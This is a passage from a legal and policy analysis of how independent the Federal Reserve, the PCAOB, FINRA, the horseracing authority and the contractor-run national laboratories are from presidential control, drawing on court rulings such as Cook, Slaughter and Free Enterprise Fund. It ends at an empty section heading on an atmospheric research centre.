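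Whitaker reasoned that anyone who votes on national monetary policy must be an officer of the United States. The President does not nominate the bank presidents, so they can only be inferior officers, who need a supervisor. Because the committee's decisions are final, the main evidence that the bank presidents have a supervisor is the Board's power to dismiss them. If the Board could use that power only for cause, two layers of job protection would separate a bank president from the White House, an arrangement the Supreme Court had rejected in 2010. On this view, bank presidents may vote on interest rates because the Board can dismiss them without cause.

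This account is somewhat strained, because the governors would be supervising people who vote alongside them and can decide the outcome when the governors disagree. But it is the Justice Department's position, and it leaves the private owners with very little control. The statute lets a Reserve Bank's directors dismiss its officers "at pleasure", but Whitaker read it to require the Board's consent when the officer sits on the rate-setting committee. He also thought the Board could keep rejecting the directors' candidates until they proposed someone it liked. If he is right, a President whose allies held four of the Board's seven seats could see all twelve bank presidents replaced.

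### Why nobody has won a case against the bank presidents

Members of Congress and private businesses sued several times in the 1970s and 1980s, arguing that people whom the President had not appointed could not set monetary policy on the Federal Open Market Committee. The courts mostly avoided ruling on the question. In 1978 an appeals court held that Representative Henry Reuss had no standing, meaning no personal injury that a court could remedy. In 1985 the same court turned away a coalition of businesses and individuals who blamed the committee's makeup for high interest rates.

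In 1986, in a case brought by Senator John Melcher, a trial judge held that the Reserve Bank presidents on the Federal Open Market Committee were private individuals and that the constitutional rules for appointing officers did not apply to them. The appeals court upheld the result for a different reason, that a senator should take such a complaint to Congress. The trial judge's ruling is the best evidence that private ownership protects the Reserve Banks, but Whitaker rejected its reasoning, arguing that the committee is an arm of the federal government no matter who owns the banks that send members to it.

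Courts have not settled whether the Reserve Banks are governmental or private. The Office of Legal Counsel cites a 1974 ruling in a Massachusetts tax case that called them "plainly and predominantly fiscal arms of the federal government", and a 1982 ruling that treated a Reserve Bank as private in a case about a man injured by one of its vehicles. *The Federal Reserve and the Constitution* (2024), a law review article, predicted that even the present Supreme Court would leave the Federal Open Market Committee alone, although some of the Court's statements on appointments and removals pointed the other way.

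### The banks that Hamilton and Jackson fought over

The Fed's defenders trace its independence to before the Constitution. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. In 1781 Congress turned to a new Bank of North America, which was partly publicly owned but whose directors answered only to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted the same arrangement for the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791. He argued that the public would trust the bank only if it was under "a private not a public Direction", because a government short of money would always want to use the bank.

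The government owned a fifth of the First Bank but had no say in choosing its directors. Congress let the charter lapse in 1811, regretted it after the War of 1812 and chartered the Second Bank in 1816. The President appointed, and could remove, five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and private stockholders chose the other 20.

Andrew Jackson could not control the Second Bank, so he set out to destroy it. In 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend its charter, which would run out in 1836, refusing "to make the rich richer and the potent more powerful". He easily won re-election that year, and in 1833 he decided to stop depositing federal money in the bank. The law left that choice to the Treasury Secretary, William Duane, who refused. Jackson fired Duane and gave the job to Roger Taney, who carried out the order. The private majority on the bank's board could not prevent this, because Jackson did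 not need to dismiss any directors.

The United States then had no central bank for almost eighty years. After the panic of 1907, Congress created the Reserve Banks, giving them twenty-year charters at first and making the charters permanent in 1927. Permanent charters may protect the Reserve Banks more than the stock does, because a President who wanted to abolish them would need Congress to pass a law. Jackson was able to end the Second Bank by vetoing the bill to renew its charter.

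### What the Court decided in *Cook*

Lisa Cook joined the Board of Governors in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021 she had claimed homes in Michigan and Georgia as her main residence at the same time. Less than half an hour later Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", and five days after that he announced that he had fired her, which no President had tried to do to a governor before. Cook denied the allegations and sued.

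On 29 June 2026, the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office during her lawsuit. Writing for the majority, Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the government's claim that the President alone decides what counts as cause, and held that courts can review the decision. They should give the President some deference, but the cause must be substantial. Courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how it relates to the governor's duties. Their main question should be whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit for the post or is an excuse to find someone "more congenial". Roberts warned that under a lower standard any past misstep could become a pretext for dismissal, and that governors would have this in mind when they voted.

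Roberts did not decide whether the mortgage allegations met that standard. Trump had not first given Cook notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, which a governor is entitled to before being dismissed. The Federal Reserve Act does not mention a hearing, but Roberts relied on two Supreme Court decisions, from 1901 and 1903, which stated that an officer with a fixed term must have one. The process can be brief and entirely in writing, but it has to include an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. A social media post telling Cook to resign did not meet these requirements.

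The majority also held that a court may keep a governor in office while the case continues. Otherwise, a President could fire a governor for no reason and control the seat for the years it might take to reach a final judgment. Roberts wrote that this would significantly interfere with the Fed's independence.

Cook's victory was partly procedural, and Trump was free to try again. In August 2026 the White House demanded that she respond to the allegations against her (ABC News, *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook*, 2026). By the end of the month she was arguing that the allegations gave him no legal grounds to fire her (Black Information Network, *Trump Tries Again To Remove Lisa Cook After Supreme Court Blocked Firing*, 2026). The courts may still have to decide how much the "cause" requirement protects her.

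### An exception based on history

The government did not ask the Court to apply the rule in *Slaughter* to the Fed, but Thomas argued in his dissent that the Court should. Roberts replied that the founders had kept the First Bank out of the President's control because they knew that even a suspicion of political interference could damage a currency. Their successors did the same for the Second Bank. The Fed is much more powerful than either bank, but Roberts thought it followed the same principle, that politicians should not control monetary policy.

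He limited the exception in a footnote. The Court was upholding the Fed with its existing powers, and did not suggest that Congress could give it new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The footnote does not bar Congress from adding such powers, but it implies that the Fed's independence might not cover them.

Thomas thought the comparison with the early banks was wrong. Those banks did not officially set monetary policy or regulate anyone, and Hamilton had defended the First Bank by saying that its powers would "only concern the disposition of its own property". Paul Warburg, whom Thomas called the architect of the 1913 Act, took the German Reichsbank as his model and had a low opinion of American banking tradition. Woodrow Wilson then insisted on adding a government board. That board writes rules for private banks, can fine them up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting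 requirements, and bans individuals from working in banking. Under the test in *Slaughter*, these are executive powers.

Roberts replied that the early banks had served as the "great regulating wheel" of the financial system. They did restrain state banks, chiefly by collecting their banknotes and demanding coin in exchange. But any large creditor could have done that, whereas the Board of Governors can give orders, so Thomas is more convincing on this point. Roberts's stronger argument is that constitutional traditions can develop, and that the early Congresses kept the management of money away from the President.

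Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the majority had settled, in a few paragraphs, a major constitutional question that neither side had raised. She also saw a conflict with *Slaughter*, asking, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" She asked whether all the Fed's current regulatory powers were close enough to monetary policy and whether history might justify other exceptions, but the majority did not say.

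Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, said he did not want to leave the question open because a President might then try to remove several governors at once, which could cause economic turmoil. That concern probably helped the Fed as much as the First Bank did. A new agency could not count on the same concern, because nobody's savings would depend on the agency yet.

### Does ownership or history do the protecting?

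A year earlier, in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Supreme Court had seemed to treat ownership as part of what protects the Fed. It let Trump keep two members of other agencies out of office while they sued. The two members had warned that a ruling against them would endanger the Fed. The majority disagreed. It called the Fed "quasi-private", said that no other agency had the same structure, and treated it as an heir to the First and Second Banks.

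Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, was glad of what she called a "bespoke Federal Reserve exception" but did not believe the majority's explanation for it. She thought the Fed's independence rested largely on *Humphrey's Executor*, like that of every other commission. The majority had cited only a 2020 footnote in which the Court assumed for the sake of argument that the Fed might have a special historical status.

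Private ownership played a smaller part in *Cook*. Roberts mentioned it, along with the Fed's control of its own budget, when he explained why "cause" must mean something substantial. His constitutional argument relied on the history of central banking and the need to keep politics out of monetary policy.

The way the Fed works also suggests that its protection does not come from private ownership. Lisa Cook sits on the Board of Governors, which has no stockholders, and she has the strongest job protection of any regulator in the country. The Reserve Banks do have stockholders, yet the Board can probably dismiss their presidents at will. Private ownership does give the Reserve Banks their own way of finding candidates, which would slow down a hostile Board but not stop it.

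### The early reappointments of December 2025

All the bank presidents' terms were due to end in February 2026. Renewal is normally a formality, but Trump wanted steeper rate cuts, and the bank presidents had resisted cuts more than his appointees on the Board had. In early December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested requiring bank presidents to have lived in their districts for three years. Kevin Hassett, then the favourite to become the next Fed chair, agreed.

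On 11 December the Board announced that it had reappointed eleven of the twelve regional bank presidents, well ahead of the usual time. The twelfth, Raphael Bostic of Atlanta, was already stepping down. Ma (2025) reported in *The Fed just 'Trump-proofed' itself with a unanimous move* that the decision was unanimous, though three of the seven governors were Trump appointees. Even Stephen Miran, who was on leave from a White House job and had once proposed letting the President fire governors and bank presidents at will, seems to have agreed. Long-term interest rates rose slightly because investors now expected fewer rate cuts.

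If Whitaker's reading of the law is correct, a new majority on the Board could still dismiss the bank presidents before their terms end. But it would have to do so openly and give written reasons, which is harder than quietly declining to renew their terms. On that reading, the economist Justin Wolfers overstated the protection when he commented that the governors had "just Trump-proofed the Fed".

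The bank presidents' security therefore depends on who sits on the Board, and in 2026 that depended partly on luck. Williams's *Who really controls the Fed board?* (2026) reported that Jerome Powell stayed on as a governor after Kevin Warsh replaced him as chair, so the President could not fill Powell's seat. In November the Democrats won the Senate, which must confirm new governors. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (2026) reproduced a post in which Nick Timiraos of the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that the Democrats' win might be the strongest check yet on Trump's effort to reshape the Fed. He described the earlier checks, including Powell's decision to stay and the court rulings, as piecemeal.

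### Could Congress copy the Fed?

Congress could easily copy the structure of the regional banks. It could create a dozen research corporations, have member companies buy their stock and elect some of their directors, and put a federal board in charge. But if that board had executive power, the President could dismiss its members at will under *Slaughter* and control the corporations through them.

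To get the Fed's protection as well, the new board would need a history like the Fed's. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception to *Slaughter* so far. It suggests that the Court might accept others if their supporters can find a founding-era precedent. The commission that managed the national debt in 1790 might be a precedent for an agency with a similar job. A government project to build AGI has no obvious precedent from that period, and giving the project to the Fed would run into the limit in Roberts's footnote.

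The First Bank would be a safer model than the Fed. Congress could charter a corporation, buy a minority of its stock, let private investors choose the directors and give it no authority over anyone else. Thomas, who wanted to end the Fed's protection, agreed that the early banks had no executive power. Because the government would not appoint a majority of the directors, the corporation would probably also fall outside the test under which Amtrak counts as part of the government.

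Such a corporation would need a permanent charter and enough independent income to survive if a President took the government's business elsewhere, as Jackson did. It would also serve its investors. Congress attached almost no control to the Reserve Banks' stock, to keep commercial banks from running monetary policy for their own benefit. If Congress limited the investors in a new corporation in the same way, someone else would have to choose the directors.

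## Does nonprofit form protect a regulator such as the PCAOB?

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, so nobody can run it for their benefit. Congress chose this form in 2002 for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the firms that audit listed companies. The board could pay well, hire outside the civil service and operate without annual funding from Congress. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, appoints the board's members and has been able to dismiss them at will since 2010.

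### Why Congress chose a nonprofit

Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telephone company, collapsed after publishing false accounts that their auditors had approved. Until then accountants had largely regulated themselves, and their professional association wrote the auditing standards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave that job to the PCAOB. The Act passed the House by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0.

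Congress modelled the board on private bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange, which discipline their own members under the SEC's supervision. Under the Act, the PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation, and its members and staff do not count as government employees under ordinary federal statutes. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010), the Supreme Court's main ruling on the board, that this status let it recruit from the private sector at salaries far above the government scale. The chair then earned $673,000 a year and the other four members $547,000 each.

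Most of the board's money comes from a fee on listed companies and brokers, and audit firms also pay an annual fee. Congress therefore has no yearly appropriation to cut. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in the 2010 case, thought this funding helped protect the board from political pressure, including from Congress.

The board has the powers of a regulator. Any firm that takes part in auditing a listed company must register with it. The board writes the auditing and ethics standards, inspects the firms, and can demand documents and testimony. It can fine a firm up to $15 million and a person up to $750,000. It can also cancel a firm's registration or permanently ban someone from working for a registered firm. Wilfully breaking one of its rules is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

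The SEC controls much of the PCAOB's work. It appoints the board's five members to staggered five-year terms, approves the board's budget, and must approve the board's rules before they take effect. It can also rewrite those rules, raise or cancel the board's penalties, and take away the board's responsibility for enforcing any part of the law. Until 2010, however, the SEC could fire a member only if it held a formal hearing and found that the member had wilfully broken the securities laws or the board's rules, wilfully abused the office, or failed without good reason to enforce the rules. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that the SEC could not have fired a member for cheating on taxes. A member who was fired could go to court.

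### The case against the board

Beckstead and Watts, a Nevada accounting firm, sued after the board inspected it, released a critical report and opened a formal investigation, which never led to a penalty. The firm and the Free Enterprise Fund, a nonprofit it belonged to, argued that the whole board was unconstitutional because it used executive power without answering to the President.

Both sides agreed that the board was part of the government under the test in *Lebron* and that its members were officers of the United States. Nobody defended it on the ground that it was private. Congress had created the board, and a federal agency appointed all its members. The nonprofit charter affected salaries and hiring, but not how much control the Constitution gave the President over the board.

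The dispute was about two layers of job protection. The SEC could dismiss a board member only for cause, and everyone in the case assumed that the President could dismiss an SEC commissioner only for cause. The Court had upheld a single layer of protection in cases where the President, or someone the President could fire at will, decided whether there was cause.

The justices held, by five votes to four, that two layers of protection from removal were unconstitutional. Roberts argued that if the SEC could fire board members at will, it would be fully responsible for what they did, and the President could hold it to account. With the protection, the commissioners were responsible only for judging whether a member's conduct met the strict standard for removal, and the President could not overrule a reasonable judgement. Roberts also worried that Congress would keep adding layers. At oral argument,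 the government would not concede that even five would be too many.

The government replied that the SEC's control over the board's rules, penalties and budget made up for its weak power to dismiss board members. Roberts thought cutting the budget or powers of the whole board was a poor way to supervise one member. He also found the SEC had no effective way to start, stop or change an individual investigation. Breyer disagreed, because the SEC could write rules directing how the board investigated.

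Breyer also considered how the President and the SEC might disagree. If the President wanted to fire a board member and the SEC did not, the member's protection made no difference, because the SEC could refuse anyway. If the SEC wanted to fire a member whom the President wanted to keep, the protection helped the President. The protection obstructed the President only when both wanted the member out but had no cause. Roberts answered that it gave the SEC an excuse for keeping a member who did the job badly. Breyer is more persuasive here, because commissioners who were safe from dismissal did not need an excuse. The ruling gave the SEC much more power over the board, but it gave the President little while the commissioners had protection of their own.

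Breyer wanted the board members' jobs to be secure because they judge cases against audit firms and because their work needs technical experts, who may not want a job they could lose over politics. He also played down the importance of dismissal, partly because no President seemed ever to have tested what counted as cause. Fifteen years later, President Trump tested it by trying to fire Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve.

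### Why the board survived

The firm wanted the Court to stop the board's work. Instead, Roberts struck out the members' job protection and left the rest of the Act in force. Because the SEC appoints the board's members, it could now fire them at will. Roberts saw no sign that Congress would have preferred having no board to having one whose members lacked that protection.

Striking out the protection also helped justify how the board's members are appointed. Because the President does not appoint them, they had to be inferior officers with a supervisor, and the SEC clearly supervised them once it could fire them at will. Roberts added that Congress was free to choose a different remedy, such as limiting the board to making recommendations.

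The President's control over the board has changed twice since 2002.

| Period | Can the President fire an SEC commissioner? | Can the SEC fire a board member? |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to June 2010 | Only for cause, as the Court assumed | Only for cause, after a formal hearing |
| June 2010 to June 2026 | Only for cause, on the same assumption | At will |
| Since *Slaughter*, June 2026 | Probably at will | At will |

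The law that created the SEC does not mention dismissal. Breyer complained that the majority had assumed the commissioners were protected, then used that assumption to strike down the board members' protection. *Slaughter* leaves the assumption with little support, because the SEC has the same kinds of power that the Supreme Court classed as executive at the FTC, and it has no for-cause clause. A dismissed SEC commissioner could sue, but would probably lose.

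The President still cannot fire a PCAOB member directly, because removal requires a vote of the SEC. But a President who can replace the commissioners can usually get that vote.

*Slaughter* also reopens the question of job protection for officials below an agency's head. Breyer had counted 573 senior officials who were protected from dismissal without cause and worked in 48 agencies whose heads were protected too, and he feared that the 2010 ruling put their jobs in doubt. If the President can now fire the heads at will, those officials have only one layer of protection. Congress could argue that PCAOB members would likewise have only one layer and restore their protection, citing older cases in which the Court upheld a single layer for some inferior officers, including a naval cadet-engineer in 1886 and an independent prosecutor in 1988. The argument would probably fail, because those officers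 had narrow jobs and the PCAOB makes rules for an industry. In 2010 Roberts also suggested that the board's old standard for dismissal, which Congress had copied from the law on private exchanges, might be unsuitable for officials with executive power.

### New chairs for new administrations

The board's leaders were changing when the presidency changed hands well before *Slaughter*. The President chooses the SEC's chair from among its commissioners and nominates people to fill vacancies, so a new President's party usually controls the SEC within months.

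In June 2021, less than five months after Joe Biden took office, the SEC (2021) announced that it had removed the PCAOB's chair, William Duhnke, and would seek candidates for all five seats. It did not accuse him of misconduct. Gary Gensler, Biden's choice to lead the SEC, said he wanted to set the board "on a path to better protect investors". According to Bloomberg's *SEC Ousts Head of Top Audit Regulator Amid Warren Pressure* (2021), progressives had demanded an overhaul, and the SEC's two Republicans opposed the dismissal. That November the SEC appointed Erica Williams as chair, along with three other new members.

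Williams left six months after the next change of President. Under her the board had written new rules at a record pace and imposed its largest penalties. In July 2025 Paul Atkins, Trump's choice to lead the SEC, said he had accepted her offer to resign. *SEC Chief Atkins Ousts Williams as PCAOB Chair Amid Regulatory Shift* (Ho, 2025) cites a source who said Atkins had asked her to go. Caroline Crenshaw, the SEC's only Democrat, called it a "compelled resignation", according to MFDF's *PCAOB Leadership Changes Highlight Regulatory Shift* (2025). The SEC never had to vote on dismissing her, and a chair who knows it can fire her at will has little reason to hold out for a vote.

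That summer, Republicans in Congress considered using their main tax and spending bill to abolish the board itself and leave its work to the SEC. MFDF reported that they dropped the measure. The board's fees would not have protected it, because Congress can repeal the law that lets it collect them.

The SEC replaced most of the board in January 2026. Thomson Reuters' *SEC names new PCAOB chairman and board members marking leadership shift* listed the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and three new members:

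- Mark Calabria, an official in the White House budget office;
- Kyle Hauptman, the chairman of the federal regulator of credit unions;
- Steven Laughton, who had been counsel to a departing member of the board.

George Botic, who had been acting chair since Williams left, kept his seat. The board, which Congress had set up as a private corporation, was now getting a member from the President's staff. Logothetis, Calabria and Laughton took their oaths at the SEC in February (PCAOB, 2026), and Hauptman took his in August (Hagy, 2026).

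### Pay, budget and policy in 2026

On 22 January 2026 the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and the other members' by 42 percent, leaving all five with roughly $320,000 a year. The previous board had proposed a cut of 20 percent (CFO Brew, 2026, *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed*).

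Atkins described the new budget as "a crucial check" on the board's authority over audit firms. As an SEC commissioner in 2007, he had complained about the board's salaries and said that if the SEC did not oversee them, "nobody else can" (quoted in Jenkins 2026). His complaint has merit, because compulsory fees fund the board and Congress does not vote on its spending each year, so few others can object. But the salaries had not risen since 2009, and high pay was one of the main advantages of the nonprofit form until the SEC took away about half of it in one vote.

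The new board has also begun to change policy. When Williams left, Ho predicted that her successors might roll back standards that auditors disliked, including those on how firms check the quality of their own work. Audit firms found these burdensome and said the board had not clearly explained what problem they would solve. In June 2026 the board proposed to rescind some of them. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reported that the proposal would drop a requirement for the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems. In August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). In November it approved a budget for 2027 that is smaller again, at $350 million, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget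 for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). The SEC must also approve the budget.

Roberts's view of accountability implies that the system is working as it should, because an elected President's policies are reaching the auditors. But the staggered five-year terms have not kept the board's membership stable. Audit firms had to prepare for strict standards under one President, and the next administration's appointees may withdraw them.

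### Regulators that belong to their industry

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms, is closer than the PCAOB to the private exchanges that Congress used as its model in 2002. It is a private nonprofit that nearly every firm selling securities to the American public must join. The government appoints none of its governors, which probably keeps it outside the *Lebron* test. Roberts drew the same contrast in 2010 when he described the PCAOB, unlike the self-regulating bodies, as "Government-created" and "Government-appointed".

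Atkins also could not have replaced FINRA's board as easily as he replaced the PCAOB's. The SEC can remove the officers and directors of a self-regulating body only for cause, under procedures like those that once protected the PCAOB. Roberts left open whether such a standard suits public officials, but he did not question it for private bodies. The drawback is that the regulated industry has more influence, and Congress created the PCAOB because it no longer trusted accountants to police themselves.

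Because FINRA is private, it cannot make final decisions on public regulation. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit described the authority of FINRA's predecessor as "entirely derivative" of the SEC's, a phrase that Breyer quoted in his dissent. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can review its penalties, but until recently a penalty could harm the firm or person penalized before the SEC reviewed it.

Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, challenged that arrangement. FINRA accused it of violating an earlier order and tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and might have put Alpine out of business before the SEC decided. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or Alpine had missed its chance to ask for a review. The ruling was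 preliminary, and the court let FINRA's hearing go ahead. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the hearing because he thought FINRA's hearing officers were probably using executive power unlawfully.

The decision protects brokerages from a private body that might ruin them by mistake. But FINRA's most severe penalty may now have to wait for review by SEC commissioners, whom the President can probably dismiss. A brokerage with connections in the White House might fare better with them than with FINRA.

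### The horseracing authority

In 2020 Congress put another private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under FTC supervision. Racehorse owners and trainers sued, and in 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the law gave too much power to a private body. The FTC could reject a rule that was inconsistent with the statute, but it had no power to change a rule it disagreed with on policy. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to rewrite the authority's rules.

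The appeals courts then disagreed about enforcement. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the new arrangement for making rules but objected that the authority could still investigate, search and charge people, with the FTC stepping in only afterwards. The Eighth Circuit sided with the authority later that year. The judges largely repeated Roberts and Breyer's argument over whether an agency controls a body's investigations if it can write general rules for them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, which had just approved the FCC's use of a private nonprofit.

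If the courts require closer supervision of the authority's investigations, the FTC will have to provide it. Whatever the courts decide, the FTC can already rewrite the authority's rules, and since *Slaughter* the President can fire any FTC commissioner who refuses to do so. Racetrack owners who object to a safety rule can therefore ask the White House to have it changed.

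## How independent are contractor-run national laboratories?

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, whose research ranges from nuclear weapons to batteries. It runs one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, with its own staff, and pays universities, companies and nonprofits to run the other 16. The directors of those 16 work for the contractors, and the President cannot fire them. The laboratories do not regulate anyone, so they avoid the constitutional objections raised against the PCAOB and the horseracing authority.

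The directors still depend on the department for money, work, buildings and security clearances. An administration can use any of these against a laboratory without breaking any law on dismissals.

### Why the Army hired a university

The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the Army's secret effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, planned to make the scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, Army officers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist he had chosen to direct the laboratory, was willing, but two other physicists, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, objected. They thought research would suffer if a scientist had to obey a superior officer who was wrong about the physics. Early in 1943, Groves agreed to keep the laboratory civilian until at least the following year. Bacher took a post there and gave notice that he would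 resign the day it became a military installation, but it never became one.

Civilian scientists needed a civilian employer, and the University of California agreed to hire them. Robert Underhill negotiated for the university without being told what the laboratory would make. The university hired the staff and bought supplies, and the Army repaid its costs. The Army also guarded the site, censored the mail and decided who could enter. The scientists could argue freely with one another at weekly meetings, but the university had almost no say in what they were building.

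In 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the Army's laboratories and kept the contractors. The Department of Energy inherited the laboratories in 1977.

### What the department controls under the contract

The modern version is called a management and operating contract. It divides responsibility between the contractor and the department as follows.

| Matter | Contractor's part | Department of Energy's part |
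|---|---|---|
| Site and equipment | Operates and maintains them | Owns nearly all of them |
| Staff | Hires, manages and dismisses them | Reimburses their pay, within limits it approves |
| Director | Chooses a candidate | Must approve the choice |
| Research | Proposes projects and carries them out | Authorises and funds them |
| Fee | Earns more for better performance | Grades the performance every year |
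| End of the contract | Can decline to continue | Can end it early without alleging any fault |

The contractor proposes a programme of work each year, but it generally cannot charge the government for a project until a department official has authorised the work. On top of its costs, it receives a fee that depends on its grades for management and security as well as science. A contract usually runs for five years at first, and good grades can earn extensions. The department can hold a competition for the next contract.

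All 16 laboratories are also federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), a category that includes centres sponsored by other agencies. Under the long-standing text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, an FFRDC meets a special long-term research need that government staff or ordinary contractors could not meet as well. It gets at least 70 percent of its financial support from the government and has unusual access to government data and facilities. In return, section 35.017 requires it to work "in the public interest with objectivity and independence" and to disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. Under the same section, a sponsoring agreement can last at most five years, and the sponsor must review the need for the centre before renewing the agreement.

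The government has used its power to end a laboratory contract early. Associated Universities, a nonprofit, had run Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island for 50 years when radioactive tritium turned up in the groundwater in 1997. Energy Secretary Federico Peña ended its contract within months, with good reason, although the contract did not require him to have one.

A contractor can also leave, which gives it some bargaining power, although it cannot take the laboratory with it. AT&T ran the Sandia weapons laboratory without a fee from 1949 until 1993, when it chose not to continue and Martin Marietta took over.

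### The contractor's freedom to decide how

In 2015 a commission that Congress had set up to review the laboratories said that the government was meant to decide what research it needed, and the contractor was meant to decide how to do it. The commission found that the department had weakened this division with detailed rules and approvals. A panel under Robert Galvin of Motorola had reached much the same view in 1995, and had proposed handing the laboratories to a nonprofit corporation with its own board. Congress did not act on the proposal.

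Contractor operation still gives the laboratories some freedom. They can recruit scientists faster than a federal agency and pay them more. Orders to the civil service do not automatically apply to laboratory scientists, so the 2026 rule that weakened civil-service job protection does not cover them. At most laboratories, the director may also spend up to 6 percent of the budget on research the laboratory chooses, within the department's rules.

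The department can impose many of the same policies through the contract, to which it can add its own directives without the contractor's consent. In January 2025 President Trump told agencies to make every contractor certify that it ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. In December 2025 the department changed the name of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado to the National Laboratory of the Rockies.

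Scientific candour is best protected where Congress has written it into law. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories must assess the condition of the weapons every year. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense may attach comments but must pass the assessments unchanged to the President, who must send them to Congress. Most laboratory research has no similar legal guarantee of reaching the President and Congress unedited.

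### Control through clearances

Scientists at a weapons laboratory need a security clearance to do most of their work, and the government decides who gets one. Oppenheimer lost his in a dispute that began in 1953, when a former congressional aide accused him of being a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information. By then he was running the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research centre in Princeton, and was only a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission.

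A three-member board heard J. Robert Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct in the debate over building a hydrogen bomb, which he had opposed. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The majority cited his character and his associations with Communists, and said it was not punishing him for his opinions.

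The timing makes it hard to believe that the commission only wanted to keep Oppenheimer away from secrets. As Rabi told the board, an agency that did not want his advice could have stopped asking for it. The Institute kept him as its director, which was his main job, but he lost his place in nuclear policy. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the 1954 decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

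The Supreme Court later gave some protection to contractors' employees. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, lost his job at a defence company in 1953 after the government withdrew his clearance based on statements from informants he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorised such a procedure. In response, Eisenhower issued an executive order that gave contractors' employees a hearing in most cases.

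A hearing before the agency does not provide independent review. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a security clearance because of his criminal record, which he had not fully disclosed, and a past drinking problem. His job required a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him. As a civil servant, Egan could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. The board could check only whether the Navy had followed the required procedure and, if the rules gave Egan a right to a transfer, whether he could have moved to a job that needed no clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance" and that the executive judges such risks unless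 Congress specifically provides otherwise.

Under *Egan*, Congress can still write stronger protections, and some judges will hear claims that revoking a security clearance violated the Constitution. In December 2025 a trial judge in Washington blocked the administration from enforcing its revocation of the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. But a scientist whose only claim is that the government misjudged the risk has little chance in court.

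An administration can also put pressure on an employer by suspending its staff's security clearances. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Krebs resigned a week later. A President could do the same to a contractor that refused to remove a laboratory's director. Suspending hundreds of clearances would halt the government's own research, so a threat to suspend those of a few senior people is more credible.

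### How the University of California lost control of Los Alamos

The University of California ran Los Alamos for 60 years without facing a competitor. In 2002 laboratory managers fired two investigators who had looked into missing equipment and improper purchases. The laboratory's director resigned. In April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced that the university would have to compete for the next contract, and Congress soon required competitions for several laboratories whose contracts had gone unchallenged for more than 50 years.

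In 2005, a company formed by the University of California, Bechtel and two other firms won the contract to run Los Alamos. The maximum annual fee rose from roughly $9 million to about $79 million, on the theory that a company with more to lose would manage more carefully. The results did not support this theory. In 2014, a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed with an organic cat litter burst in an underground repository and shut it for almost three years. The Energy Department cut that year's fee by about 90 percent and declined to extend the contract. In 2018, it awarded the contract to a new partnership of the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research nonprofit Battelle.

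There is little sign that either change was an attempt to control what scientists said. The department had reasonable complaints about management, and the university kept a role throughout. But the episode shows how easily a sponsor can replace a contractor, and a sponsor with worse motives could use the same procedure. Most employees kept working in the same government buildings, for a new company and under a new pension plan.

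### The attempt to break up the atmospheric research centre

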